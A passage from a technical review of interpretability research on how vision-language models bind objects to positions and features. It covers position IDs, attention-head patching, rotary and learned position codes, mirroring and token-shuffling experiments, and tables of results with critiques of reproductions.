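Results on photographs are mixed. With a grid with symbols added, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-4o and from 44% to 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the grid lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 90% to 86% on the easiest set of questions about whether a particular object was present. The model tended to miss objects that crossed a grid line. Izadi and colleagues' simpler lines raised GPT-4o's accuracy on spatial relations in photographs from 69% to 77%, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 80% to 77%.

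### Binding speech to speakers

Models sometimes start with separate labels for image and text. *Who Says What* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2026) studied models that also process sound, using videos in which four animals each say the name of a country. The models labelled each utterance by when it occurred and each animal by where it was on the screen. To work out who said "Japan", a model retrieved the time of that utterance, converted it into a place, and then retrieved the animal there.

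Patching supported this sequence in video-SALMONN2+, a 7-billion-parameter model. When Jung and colleagues copied vectors from a video in which the times of two utterances were swapped, the answer shifted towards the other animal. The effect was strongest at the word "Japan" in the middle to late layers. At the final token, copying vectors from a video in which the animals' places were swapped had more effect.

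The models performed poorly without help, so the prompt in these tests named the speakers of the other three countries. A model could then find the remaining animal by elimination, which makes the experiment weaker evidence of how models handle ordinary videos. Jung and colleagues traced most of the errors that models made without this help to the conversion from time to place. Inserting the correct labels at that stage improved accuracy.

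Drawing a box around whoever is speaking makes the conversion easier, because it shows the time and the place together. A separate speaker-detection model can add the boxes automatically. After brief fine-tuning on such videos, accuracy on conversation benchmarks rose by 3.5 to 9.7%, depending on the model.

### How image training changes binding in text

Training on images can also change how a model binds words. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer transformer on a text task. Each prompt lists coloured shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle", and then assigns an item to each shape, such as item A to the circle and item B to the triangle. The question gives a colour, and the model has to name the item assigned to the shape of that colour. For "red", the answer is item A.

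The model learned to do this perfectly with up to eight objects, the most used in training. On longer lists, of up to 32 objects, its average accuracy was 37.2%. The researchers then trained it on the same task with pictures in place of the first list, and then on a mixture of 80% text and 20% pictures. Training still never included more than eight objects at once, but the model's accuracy on longer lists of text rose to 69.5%.

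Before the image training, the model used positional binding. It separately looked up "red" in the first list and the circle in the second, and found that both belonged to pair 1. Matching the two numbers gave item A. This resembles a binding ID that consists of an order number. The method works for up to eight pairs but tends to fail for later ones, because the model was never trained to use their numbers.

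After the image training, the model mostly used symbolic binding, which matches content instead of order. It copied "red" into the vector for "circle" in the first list. At the circle in the second list, it then retrieved "red" from that vector, so it could find item A by the colour in the question. Some versions of the model used the colour to find the shape, then the shape to find the item. Neither method needs an order number, so both can work with longer lists.

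Buzeta and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of binding by patching between pairs of inputs where order and content led to different answers. In the final layer, the text-only model followed order almost exclusively, while the image-trained model mostly followed content. Consistent with this, probes could read an object's colour from the vector of its shape word much better in the image-trained model.

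The researchers' explanation is that a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position is no help in finding the answer and the model has to use content. Another possibility is that pictures simply take up more tokens than words, which gives the model practice with longer inputs. To test this, they put meaningless tokens between the pairs in the text:

| Training | Average accuracy on longer lists (%) | Standard error |
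|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.2 | 4.0 |
| Text with extra tokens | 57.5 | 6.8 |
| Text and images | 69.5 | 3.3 |
| Text and images with extra tokens | 83.6 | 2.1 |

Longer inputs evidently explain part of the improvement. Given the standard errors, the 12-point difference between extra tokens and images could be due to chance. The comparison between the two models with extra tokens, where images added 26 points, is more convincing. It shows that images contribute something besides length, but it does not show that the arbitrary positions of the shapes are responsible.

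Buzeta and colleagues also compared three generations of Qwen language models with the VLMs built from them. The models read up to 400 statements about where people live, plus statements about what they like to eat, and had to say where the person who likes a certain food lives. The researchers measured how strongly each model relied on content relative to order.

| Generation | Accuracy, language model (%) | Accuracy, VLM (%) | Content/order ratio, language model | Content/order ratio, VLM |
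|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5 | 39.9 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 48.2 | 63.5 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

All three VLMs rely more on content than their language models do, and Qwen3 shows the largest shift and the largest gain in accuracy. But Qwen2's accuracy hardly changed, even though its ratio rose more than Qwen2.5's. The VLMs may also differ from the language models in other parts of their training, so the comparison supports the small-model experiment but doesn't show that images caused the gains.

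## Position as the index for retrieving an object's features

Suppose a VLM receives an image with an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, and has to complete the caption "There is an orange triangle and a". It has to work out which object the caption hasn't mentioned, then name that object's colour and shape. The model could do this by keeping track of the objects by position. The orange triangle is on the left, so the missing object must be the one on the right, which is a purple triangle.

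Rim Assouel and colleagues found that VLMs retrieve an object's features using an internal index for its position, which the researchers call a position ID. The 2025 preprint of *Visual symbolic mechanisms* examined one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and focused on two kinds of attention head, which are separate attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel. The conference version, published at ICLR 2026, covers seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and describes three kinds of head.

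### Three stages in Qwen2-VL

| Kind of head | Layers | Where it acts | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | 12–16 | At the words "orange triangle" | Left |
| ID selection | 18–19 | At the final token | Right |
| Feature retrieval | 20–27 | At the final token | Purple, triangle |

Assouel and colleagues first looked for this sequence in the residual stream. They took vectors from many trials, with up to nine objects per image, and measured how similar each pair of vectors was. If the vectors encode only an object's place, the similarity between two trials should be

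S = 1 − D/D_max

where *D* is the distance between the object's places in the two trials and D_max is the largest such distance. If they encode only features, the similarity should be 1 when colour and shape both match, ½ when one matches and 0 when neither does. The better the measured similarities correlate with one of these patterns, the more the vectors reflect that kind of information.

The vectors at the comma after each object's description in the caption matched that object's position best in layers 14 to 17. The vectors at the final token matched the missing object's position best in layers 18 to 21 and its features best in layers 23 to 26. The model therefore represents the missing object's position before its features.

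In the preprint, the heads' attention patterns fit these roles. ID retrieval heads attend from an object's words in the caption mostly to that object's image tokens. ID selection heads attend from the final token to the caption, mainly to the most recently named object. Feature retrieval heads attend to the image tokens of the missing object.

### How patching isolates each kind of head

To find out which heads matter for the answer, the researchers copied the output of one head at a time from a second run into the first. They used 50 pairs of runs for each kind of head. Both runs had the same caption, but the images differed:

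| Heads | Difference in the second image | Where the output is copied | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | The triangles have swapped places | "orange triangle" | Orange |
| ID selection | The triangles have swapped places | Final token | Orange |
| Feature retrieval | The purple triangle is pink | Final token | Pink |

In the swapped image, the orange triangle is on the right, so an ID retrieval head outputs "right" at the words "orange triangle". When the researchers copy this output into the first run, the ID selection heads should select "left" as the position of the missing object. The feature retrieval heads then retrieve "orange" from the left of the original image, so the model should name the orange triangle twice.

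The test for ID selection heads uses the same images but copies head outputs at the final token. In the swapped image, the missing purple triangle is on the left, so an ID selection head outputs "left". Copying that output into the run on the original image again leads to the answer "orange". This is not the correct answer in either run, so the copied output must have changed the position the model retrieved the color from. A feature retrieval head outputs "purple" in both runs, so copying its output changes nothing.

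In the test for feature retrieval heads, the missing object is on the right in both images. ID selection heads therefore give the same output in both runs, and only a head that carries the colour itself can shift the answer towards pink.

The effect of each head is its mediation score:

s = (M*[a*] − M*[a]) − (M[a*] − M[a])

Here *a* is the original answer and *a\** the predicted one. M[a] is the model's logit, or raw output, for answer *a* in the original run, and M\* is the same for the patched run. If "purple" leads "orange" by 5 before patching and by 2 afterwards, the head's score is −2 − (−5) = 3. A head can therefore have a positive score even if the model still answers "purple".

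The highest-scoring heads were in the layers listed in the first table. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best single head scored roughly 0.2 for ID retrieval, 0.5 for ID selection and 2 for feature retrieval. Many heads probably contribute to ID retrieval, so changing one has little effect.

The blog post *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* independently repeated most of these experiments. It found the same order of stages in most models, and also in Idefics2-8B, which was not among the seven. But in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the three kinds of head were mixed across layers. The reproduction used only one pair of runs per condition, so its scores are much noisier than the originals.

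### Swapping places in the attention keys

If feature retrieval heads find an object by its position ID, the keys of the object's image tokens must contain that ID. The preprint tested this with four objects of different shapes and colours in a 2×2 grid. Qwen2-VL-7B had to name the colour of a given shape. The researchers averaged the keys at places A and B over many images and took the difference:

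D = E[key at B − key at A]

Averaging cancels out the objects' features and leaves the part of the key that depends on position. The researchers then added *D* to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. This gives the object at B the key of an object at A, so a query for position A should retrieve the colour of the object at B.

When the researchers made this swap in layers 21 to 28, where the feature retrieval heads are, the model named the other object's colour in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The swap was much less effective in the earlier layers alone or in all layers at once.

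Swapping the objects' positions in the attention values in layers 5 to 15 also had a significant effect on the answers. This suggests that earlier layers use an object's features to find its position, so the position is in the values. Later layers seem to do the reverse, using the position to find the features, so the position is in the keys.

In the conference version, the key swap was also highly effective in six models. The reproduction did not get similar results, even after recomputing the mediation scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 36 samples and changing a prompt that made the LLaVA models stop without answering. The result may depend on details such as which tokens count as part of an object, so the evidence from the key swap is weaker than the original success rates suggest.

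### Relative places and reading order

A position ID could indicate an object's position in the whole image or its position relative to the other objects. To distinguish the two, Assouel and colleagues placed four objects in a 2×2 block within a 3×3 grid. The block could be in any corner of the grid, so it always covered the centre cell. The object in that cell is at the bottom right of the block when the block is in the grid's top left corner, but at the top left of the block when the block is in the grid's bottom right corner.

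In the Qwen models, vectors at the final token matched the object's place in the block much better than its place in the image. A patching test supported this finding. The researchers took the ID of an object that was missing from the caption and was in the centre of one image but at the bottom right of its block. They inserted this ID into a run on another image, whose caption omitted two objects, one in the centre of the image and one at the bottom right of the block. The Qwen models tended to name the object at the bottom right of the block. The LLaVA models showed a weaker preference, perhaps because they receive position information differently or had less training data. The reproduction obtained similar results.

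The IDs may also be order numbers. The bottom right object in a 2×2 block is always the fourth in reading order, so this experiment can't distinguish "bottom right" from "fourth". In the preprint's tests, Qwen2-VL-7B always listed four objects in a 2×2 grid from left to right and top to bottom, and it tended to do the same with irregular layouts. Swapping the first object's ID with another object's made the model start its list with that other object every time. Some ID retrieval heads attended to the next object in reading order instead of the one the caption was describing.

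### Photographs and other tasks

To test more realistic images, Assouel and colleagues rendered 200 scenes with two animals of different colours, for example on a beach or in a museum. The animals' exact places varied, but one was always clearly to the left of the other. For each relevant head, the researchers averaged the outputs for "left" and "right", then changed the output *o* in a new scene to

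o + α(d_target − d_original)

where *d* is the average for each place and α sets the size of the change. For feature retrieval heads, they changed the queries instead. The model switched to the intended animal in more than 79% of cases for every kind of head and all seven models. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many values of α and numbers of heads and reported the best combination. In the reproduction, changing the ID retrieval heads did not work as well in the LLaVA models.

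Objects in COCO photographs have no obvious order, so the researchers used the order in which each model listed them. They averaged the outputs of the ID selection heads just before the model named the first object, then inserted this average into runs on other photographs just before the model named the second object. The models tended to repeat the first object, as predicted. But the average came from before the model had named anything, so it may have encoded the start of a list rather than a position in the photograph.

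Adding the correct object's ID, taken from the missing-object task, also made five models more accurate on questions such as "What is the color of the object that is directly above the blue square?" The other two models were already nearly perfect. This shows that the models can use the same IDs in a different task, but not how they work out which place is above the square, because the researchers supplied that place.

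Another experiment tested whether the heads matter for counting by having Qwen2.5-VL-32B list and count three to eight objects. Disabling the 250 heads with the highest mediation scores, of 2,560 in total, reduced its accuracy to zero, while disabling the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it at almost 70%. The reproduction found little difference between disabling high- and low-scoring heads, so the role of position IDs in counting remains uncertain.

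### Weakened position IDs as a cause of errors

Visual search tests show that models make more binding errors when objects share colours or shapes. In a preprint, Assouel and colleagues examined whether position IDs are responsible. They compared images of nine objects, each with a unique colour and shape, to images of nine objects that combined only three colours and three shapes. They also compared images of 16 objects drawn from nine colours and nine shapes to images of 16 objects that combined four of each.

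When overlap was high, the vectors matched the objects' places less well, both at the caption's words and the final token. To test whether this caused errors, the researchers averaged vectors from low-overlap images in which the missing object was in the same place, then inserted the average into runs on high-overlap images. In the preprint, they replaced the whole residual-stream vector at the final token in layer 18, but in the conference version they replaced only the outputs of ID selection heads.

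The table shows accuracy in percent. The Qwen2-VL figures come from the preprint, and the other original figures come from the conference version. The reproduction used nine objects.

| Model | Original: low overlap | Original: high overlap | Original: high overlap, inserted ID | Reproduction: low overlap | Reproduction: high overlap | Reproduction: high overlap, inserted ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
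| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects | 99 | 89 | 94 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects | 79 | 59 | 70 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91 | 69 | 80 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 | 51 | 62 | 98 | 96 | 99 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70 | 28 | 32 | 67 | 45 | 49 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75 | 41 | 52 | 76 | 70 | 78 |

In the preprint, inserting a clearer ID recovered about half of the accuracy lost to overlap. In the conference version, it recovered between 11% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) and 50% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B). The reproduction found small gains in three models and slight losses in the other two, but its Qwen models had little room to improve because they made few errors even when overlap was high. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on high-overlap images was 51% in the original study and 96% in the reproduction, so how much overlap reduces accuracy also depends heavily on the details of the test.

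The two versions of the paper differ on the cause. The preprint leaves open why overlap weakens position IDs. The conference version attributes the errors to interference during ID retrieval. This explanation is plausible. Suppose the caption mentions a red square at the top left, and the image also contains a red circle at the top right and a blue square at the bottom left. If the words "red square" attend to all three, the retrieved ID might be

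0.6 · top left + 0.2 · top right + 0.2 · bottom left

With several such mixtures, the model could no longer identify the place the caption omits. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B does go mainly to distractors that share a feature with the target.

But the intervention doesn't show that the errors start during ID retrieval, because it changes the result of ID selection. It also gives the model the missing object's location, which should help regardless of why the model chose the wrong place. Inserting IDs into failed low-overlap runs would show whether the benefit is specific to overlap. Accuracy stays well below the low-overlap level in most models, so either the inserted ID doesn't fully replace the weak one or overlap also disrupts feature retrieval.

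Jung and colleagues made a more informative comparison in their work on matching speech to speakers. Correcting the IDs at the selection stage raised accuracy, but correcting them at the retrieval stage had little effect. Selection in their videos meant converting a time into a place, so the result may not apply to still images. The same comparison on images with high overlap would test the conference version's explanation directly.

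### Are binding IDs in images position IDs?

The Shapes task seems to contradict the idea that position serves as the index, because the binding that Saravanan and colleagues found there persisted when the objects' positions in the token sequence were swapped.

But that exchange changed only the rotary codes, not the information about place in the objects' vectors. The key swap in the conference version also acts before the model applies rotary codes, and it changed the answers without changing the rotary codes. The two results are compatible, since both suggest that the relevant index is stored in the vectors themselves.

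The binding vector estimated in that task may itself be a difference in place. If an object's vector includes a term *p* for its place as well as a separate label *b*, the subtraction used to estimate the binding vector leaves

Δ = [p(place 1) − p(place 0)] + [b(1) − b(0)]

Object 0 was always in one place and object 1 in the other, so the experiment cannot separate the two brackets. The key swap in the preprint relies on the same kind of subtraction, but with attention keys instead of residual-stream vectors. The two studies may therefore have measured the same thing under different names.

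The order of the tokens supports this interpretation. The image comes before the text, so any label on an object's image tokens must come from the image. The two objects cover the same number of patches and, apart from colour and shape, differ mainly in position. The label is therefore probably the object's position, or something the model derives from it, such as reading order.

An item in the text could then get the same label through the object's colour. At the words "green object", ID retrieval heads would fetch the sphere's position ID from the image, and the model would copy that ID from those words to the item's letter. When the question mentions the sphere, the model would retrieve the same ID and use it to find the letter. No experiment has tested this whole sequence.

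*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) provides evidence for one part of this process, the transfer of an object's place from the image to the words. The study tested LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B on questions about the relative position of two objects. From each object's vector, the researchers subtracted the average for objects with the same colour and shape, then averaged the results for each place. They did this separately for the objects' image tokens and for the words naming the objects in the question.

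They then replaced the image tokens with those from an image with the two objects swapped. This moved the vectors at the question's words towards the new positions and reversed 51 to 69% of the answers, averaged over all layers. The vectors at these words evidently take on information about where the objects are in the image.

Song and colleagues also found place vectors when only text described the scene, both in the VLMs and in the language models they were built from. These vectors reflected the places the text described, not the order in which it mentioned the objects. The binding IDs Feng and Steinhardt found in language models seem closer to order numbers, as does the "positional binding" that Buzeta and colleagues describe. Language models can apparently use either kind of index, depending on the task.

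Position IDs are best understood as a kind of binding ID in which the shared label comes from an object's place. It is still unknown whether the label in the Shapes task is a place or an order number. It would help to estimate the binding vector from side-by-side objects and apply it to objects placed one above the other. The vector should still swap the items if it encodes "first" and "second", but not if it encodes "left" and "right".

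## How two-dimensional position reaches the language model

To use position IDs, a language model needs to know where in the image each token came from, but it receives the tokens as a single sequence. LLaVA-1.5, for example, cuts an image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and passes on the 576 tokens row by row. Counting from 0, the patch in row *r* and column *c* has the sequence position

m = 24r + c

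When a grid 24 patches wide is flattened row by row, a patch is one step from the patch to its right and 24 steps from the patch below it. The last patch of a row is also one step from the first patch of the next row, at the opposite edge of the image. *C^2ROPE* (2026) calls this a loss of spatial locality along the columns.

The layout can still be recovered after flattening, since dividing *m* by 24 gives the row, with the column as the remainder. But the language model would have to learn this division, and for many widths if images vary in size. It doesn't need to if the token vectors already contain information about their position in the image, which they can get from the vision encoder's position code.

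### Position codes

The simplest code is a table of learned vectors. Before its first layer, the encoder adds the vector for each place to the patch at that place:

x(r, c) = patch(r, c) + e(r, c)

LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 577 position vectors, one for each patch and one for a summary token. The vectors start with no information about which patches are neighbours and acquire it during training. When *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reduces them to two dimensions, they form distinct rows and columns.

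A rotary code adds nothing to the token's vector. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle θm, where *m* is the token's position and θ differs from pair to pair. Leaving out the scaling factor, the attention score between tokens *i* and *j* is then

sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ R(mⱼ − mᵢ) kⱼ

where R is the rotation. The score depends on the offset between the tokens, not on their absolute positions.

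In this example, one pair has θ = 10°, a query of (1, 0) and a key of (0, 1). Rotating the key by an angle φ gives (−sin φ, cos φ), so the score is −sin φ. A two-dimensional rotary code rotates some pairs by column and others by row. The table compares a one-dimensional code with a pair that rotates by column.

| Neighbouring patch | 1D offset | 1D angle | 1D score | Column offset | Column angle | Column score |
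|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 10° | −0.17 | 1 | 10° | −0.17 |
| Left | −1 | −10° | 0.17 | −1 | −10° | 0.17 |
| Below | 24 | 240° | 0.87 | 0 | 0° | 0 |

Both versions give the left neighbour a higher score than the right one. In the one-dimensional code, the patch below scores highest because 24 steps happen to add up to 240°. In the two-dimensional code, vertical distance has no effect on this pair.

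Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses a two-dimensional rotary code, InternVL3's uses learned vectors and Qwen3-VL's uses both. A rotary code changes the attention weights between patches but not the values being averaged. If an image is a uniform grey, every weighted average of its patches is the same, so Qwen2.5-VL's language model receives copies of a single vector, as *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) points out. Position can therefore enter Qwen2.5-VL's tokens only through differences between patches. For example, a token on a cup might give more weight to the patches on its left, and so record that a plate is there. Gemma 3's encoder adds learned vectors, so its tokens differ by position even when the image is uniform.

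The Qwen language models have a second, multimodal rotary code, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*. Each token has three coordinates, p = (t, h, w), for time, height and width, and each pair of numbers in the query and key rotates by one of them. For a text token, all three coordinates are equal, so the code works like a one-dimensional one. All tokens from one image share the same *t*, so the offset between two of them is

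p_b − p_a = (0, h_b − h_a, w_b − w_a)

InternVL3's language model has only a one-dimensional code.

### Mirroring the code without touching the image

Flipping an image horizontally changes three things at once: the content inside each patch, the position that the encoder's code gives to that content, and the order in which it reaches the language model. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, changed them separately. To mirror the encoder's code, they left every pixel in place and replaced each patch's column *w* with

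w′ = W − 1 − w

where *W* is the number of columns. With 24 columns, a patch in column 2 gets the code for column 21. In the example above, the right neighbour's offset becomes −1 and its score changes from −0.17 to 0.17. For learned vectors, they rearranged the table in the same way.

They used the 383 left-right questions in CV-Bench, each with two options, and compared the model's answers for the original and flipped images. They also measured how many answers changed among the questions the model had answered correctly on both images.

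| Model | Matches flipped-image answer, no edit (%) | Matches flipped-image answer, encoder mirrored (%) | Correct answers changed, encoder mirrored (%) | Correct answers changed, language model's width coordinates mirrored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 2.5 |

Mirroring the encoder's width code changed only 3 to 8% of the correct answers to up-down questions. Mirroring the language model's width coordinates changed at most 2.8% of the correct answers to left-right questions in any model, order of options or way of dividing the image into tiles.

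In the opposite test, the researchers flipped the pixels but restored the original width coordinates. Consistent with the earlier result, the models moved away from the flipped-image answer on 76 to 91% of questions. The orientation of the content inside the patches evidently matters little for telling left from right.

This follows partly from the architecture, because a vision transformer treats a patch nearly the same way wherever it is, apart from the position code. Mirroring the code therefore produces nearly the same vectors as moving every patch to the opposite side, except that each vector keeps its old place in the sequence. If a cup is on the left, its vectors now indicate "right", while their sequence positions still indicate "left". The models' answers match the vectors rather than the sequence positions, as they did in the Shapes task.

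Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers depend mostly on how patches attend across the whole image in the encoder's last layer, although the position information may arise earlier. The encoder has 32 layers, but patches can attend to the whole image in only four of them. Mirroring the position code in just those four changed 95.4% of the correct answers, as many as mirroring it in every layer. Mirroring it in the last layer alone changed 72.5%, while mirroring it in all 28 layers with local attention changed only 6.7%.

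### Necessary and sufficient

Cui, Yang and colleagues call the encoder's code "sufficient" to the degree that changing only that code makes the model answer as it would for the flipped image. They don't mean that the code could produce an answer without the rest of the model.

Earlier work had shown that the code is necessary. In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set coordinates to zero in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested the model on What'sUp photographs with four answer options. The table shows percent accuracy for each correct answer.

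| Coordinates set to zero | Left | Right | On | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 91 | 100 | 84 |
| Encoder's columns | 1 | 1 | 36 | 54 |
| Encoder's rows | 47 | 79 | 32 | 29 |
| Language model's rows and columns | 60 | 89 | 99 | 81 |

Without column information, the model got nearly all the left and right questions wrong, so it must have mostly answered "on" or "under" instead. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose encoder uses learned position vectors, was similarly dependent on them. Shuffling these vectors lowered its accuracy on What'sUp from 98.7% to 12.3%, but it still matched attributes to objects as well as before.

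Removing a code can also damage the vectors in other ways, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show what the code contributed. The mirror test is more specific because the answer should change to the opposite side. It also provides causal support for the idea, from other studies, that the encoder's code is the source of both the strips of position information in background tokens and the spatial IDs at object words.

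### How much of the effect is disruption?

Because the model has only two options, any change to a "left" answer makes it "right", even if the edit only confused the model. To estimate this effect, Cui, Yang and colleagues rearranged the columns in other ways.

One control shifted the code by half the width of the grid, so that column 2 of 24 became column 14. This changed 78 to 84% of the correct answers, nearly as many as the mirror. The shift isn't a neutral control, because it reverses the left-right order of two objects on opposite sides of the midline. But in InternVL3-2B, the shift changed a larger share of answers when it kept the objects' order (97%) than when it reversed that order (83%), so the reversal cannot explain the shift's effect in that model.

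Random rearrangements are more informative. The researchers located both objects in 57 to 63% of the questions and compared rearrangements that reversed the objects' order with ones that kept it. In Qwen3-VL-4B, about 45% of the answers changed when the order was reversed and about 17% when it was kept. Across four models, the difference was 19 to 31 percentage points. The answers therefore tend to follow the order of the objects in the code, but the disruption itself also changes many of them. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the objects' order from the effect of the half of the image in which the code places the object in question.

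What'sUp has four answer options, which makes it easier to tell a reversal from confusion. If the edit merely confused the model, only about a third of the changed answers should land on the opposite side. The mirror changed nearly all the correct left-right answers, and moved 72% of them to the opposite side in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 95% in InternVL3-2B. In the Qwen models, random rearrangements mostly moved less than a third of the changed answers to the opposite side. The half-grid shift again resembled the mirror, which suggests that the direction reverses only when the new layout is coherent. Even so, the mirror moved 28% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to "on" or "under".

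A test without fixed options supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw a box around an object that the prompt described as on the left or right. With the mirrored code, the box matched the one for the flipped image in 57% of cases, compared with 4% for the unedited model.

The mirror also lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5-VL models on CV-Bench's counting questions by 16 to 18 points, whereas flipping the actual image made no difference. With the mirror, the models could no longer read single printed words, although about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse order.

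### Does the language model use its own coordinates?

In Qwen2.5-VL, mirroring the width coordinates is a weak test of whether the language model uses them. The multimodal code assigns width to the pairs that rotate most slowly, by at most 0.000178 radians per step. In an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring changes no angle by more than 35 × 0.000178 = 0.0062 radians, or about a third of a degree. This could hardly have had an effect even if the model uses width.

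InternVL3-2B provides a better test. Mirroring the positions within each row changed its rotation angles by 0.32 radians on average, yet only 2.5% of the correct left-right answers changed. Reversing the order of the tokens within each row while keeping each token's coordinates changed 2.0% of the correct answers in InternVL3-2B and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B.

The language model may still use its own position information when the encoder provides none. Removing the encoder's width code lowered left-right accuracy to about 50%, which is chance level. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 47 questions correctly on both the original and the flipped image, and InternVL3-2B answered 44. Mirroring the token order and the language model's coordinates together changed about 30% of those answers.

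When an image is divided into tiles, the encoder also cannot indicate how the tiles are arranged. If InternVL3-2B receives an image as two tiles side by side, the encoder processes each one separately with the same position code, so only their order shows which is on the left. Left-right accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 66.7% with two tiles, and to 63.0% when the researchers swapped their order. By default, InternVL3 also receives a small version of the whole image, and the order of the tiles then has little effect.

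### Height, depth and remaining errors

Up-down answers depend less consistently on the encoder's code. Mirroring the code's rows changed 51% of the correct up-down answers on CV-Bench in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and 70% in InternVL3-2B. On What'sUp, it changed about 80%. One reason may be that photographs often show which object supports another, so the model can recognise that a cup is on a table from the content alone.

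The rows also matter for depth, because models tend to treat the object higher in the picture as farther away. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the rows changed 51% of the depth answers that followed this rule and 17% of those that went against it. Other rearrangements of the rows had a similar but weaker effect. The model evidently needs the row code to apply the rule, but the experiment doesn't show that mirroring the code reverses the rule.

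To relate two objects correctly, a model must know where they are and which role each plays in the question. When the researchers swapped the two objects in questions the models had got wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B repeated the same relation in 64 to 93% of cases. For instance, a model would say that the cup was left of the plate and also that the plate was left of the cup. The models may have failed to bind each object to its role, but they could also have failed to locate the objects or ignored the second one.

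### Shuffling image tokens

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B by shuffling the image tokens at random just before they entered the language model. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Benchmark | Original order (%) | Shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| POPE, presence of objects | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| GQA, questions about objects and relations | 61.4 | 58.6 |
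| CV-Bench, 2D questions | 56.6 | 56.3 |

*Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) also found drops of at most 2% in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, but a larger drop in LLaVA-OneVision.

The shuffling result doesn't show that the model has lost the layout, though Qi and colleagues conclude from it that these models treat an image largely as a "bag of tokens". Shuffling removes only the position information that the language model supplies. The encoder has already added its learned position vectors, and each token keeps that information when it is moved. The result is therefore consistent with the mirroring study.

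The benchmarks are also undemanding. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with the 576 tokens averaged into one, accuracy fell by no more than 8.5%. Cui, Yang and colleagues report that shuffling does sharply lower LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on their own synthetic test, where the meaning of the scene gives no clue to the answer. This seems to conflict with the mirroring results. LLaVA-1.5 may rely more on token order than the newer models, or random shuffling may do more damage than mirroring, which keeps neighbouring tokens together.

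Qi and colleagues attribute the lack of sensitivity to the length, or norm, of the image-token vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, these norms range from about 10 to 1,000, compared with 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. An attention score can be written as

s = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos φ / √d

where position affects only the angle φ. According to their argument, long image vectors would produce scores large enough to drown out the text, so the model learns to scale them down. The image tokens then receive little attention, and changes in φ make little difference.

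This argument is incomplete because LLaVA-1.5's language model rescales every vector to a standard size before it computes queries and keys, so a large norm cannot directly enlarge the attention scores. Large norms could still matter, because a layer's output of ordinary size barely changes a residual-stream vector a hundred times longer.

Retraining LLaVA-1.5 with image vectors about as long as text vectors modestly supported the explanation. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3% on the synthetic test and from 56.6% to 59.9% on CV-Bench's 2D questions. Within the synthetic test, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.0% on questions about a colour's absolute position, such as which colour is at the bottom, but fell from 34.4% to 32.8% on questions about the relative positions of shapes. Adding features from the encoder's intermediate layers raised the overall synthetic score further, to 64.8%. These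 layers may keep local detail that the final layer loses.

### Training with other encoders and codes

If flattening and CLIP-style encoders cause spatial errors, changing them should help. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* by training versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with four encoders. Besides CLIP and SigLIP, they used SigLIP2, which adds objectives that encourage local detail, and AIMv2, which learns to generate image patches and text. They trained each version with and without a two-dimensional rotary code, and the table gives the accuracy of both.

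| Encoder | CV-Bench, 2D questions (%) | VSR, spatial relations (%) | CountBenchQA, counting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0 → 44.3 | 55.8 → 57.2 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 41.2 → 42.5 | 54.9 → 57.7 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 73.9 → 71.9 |

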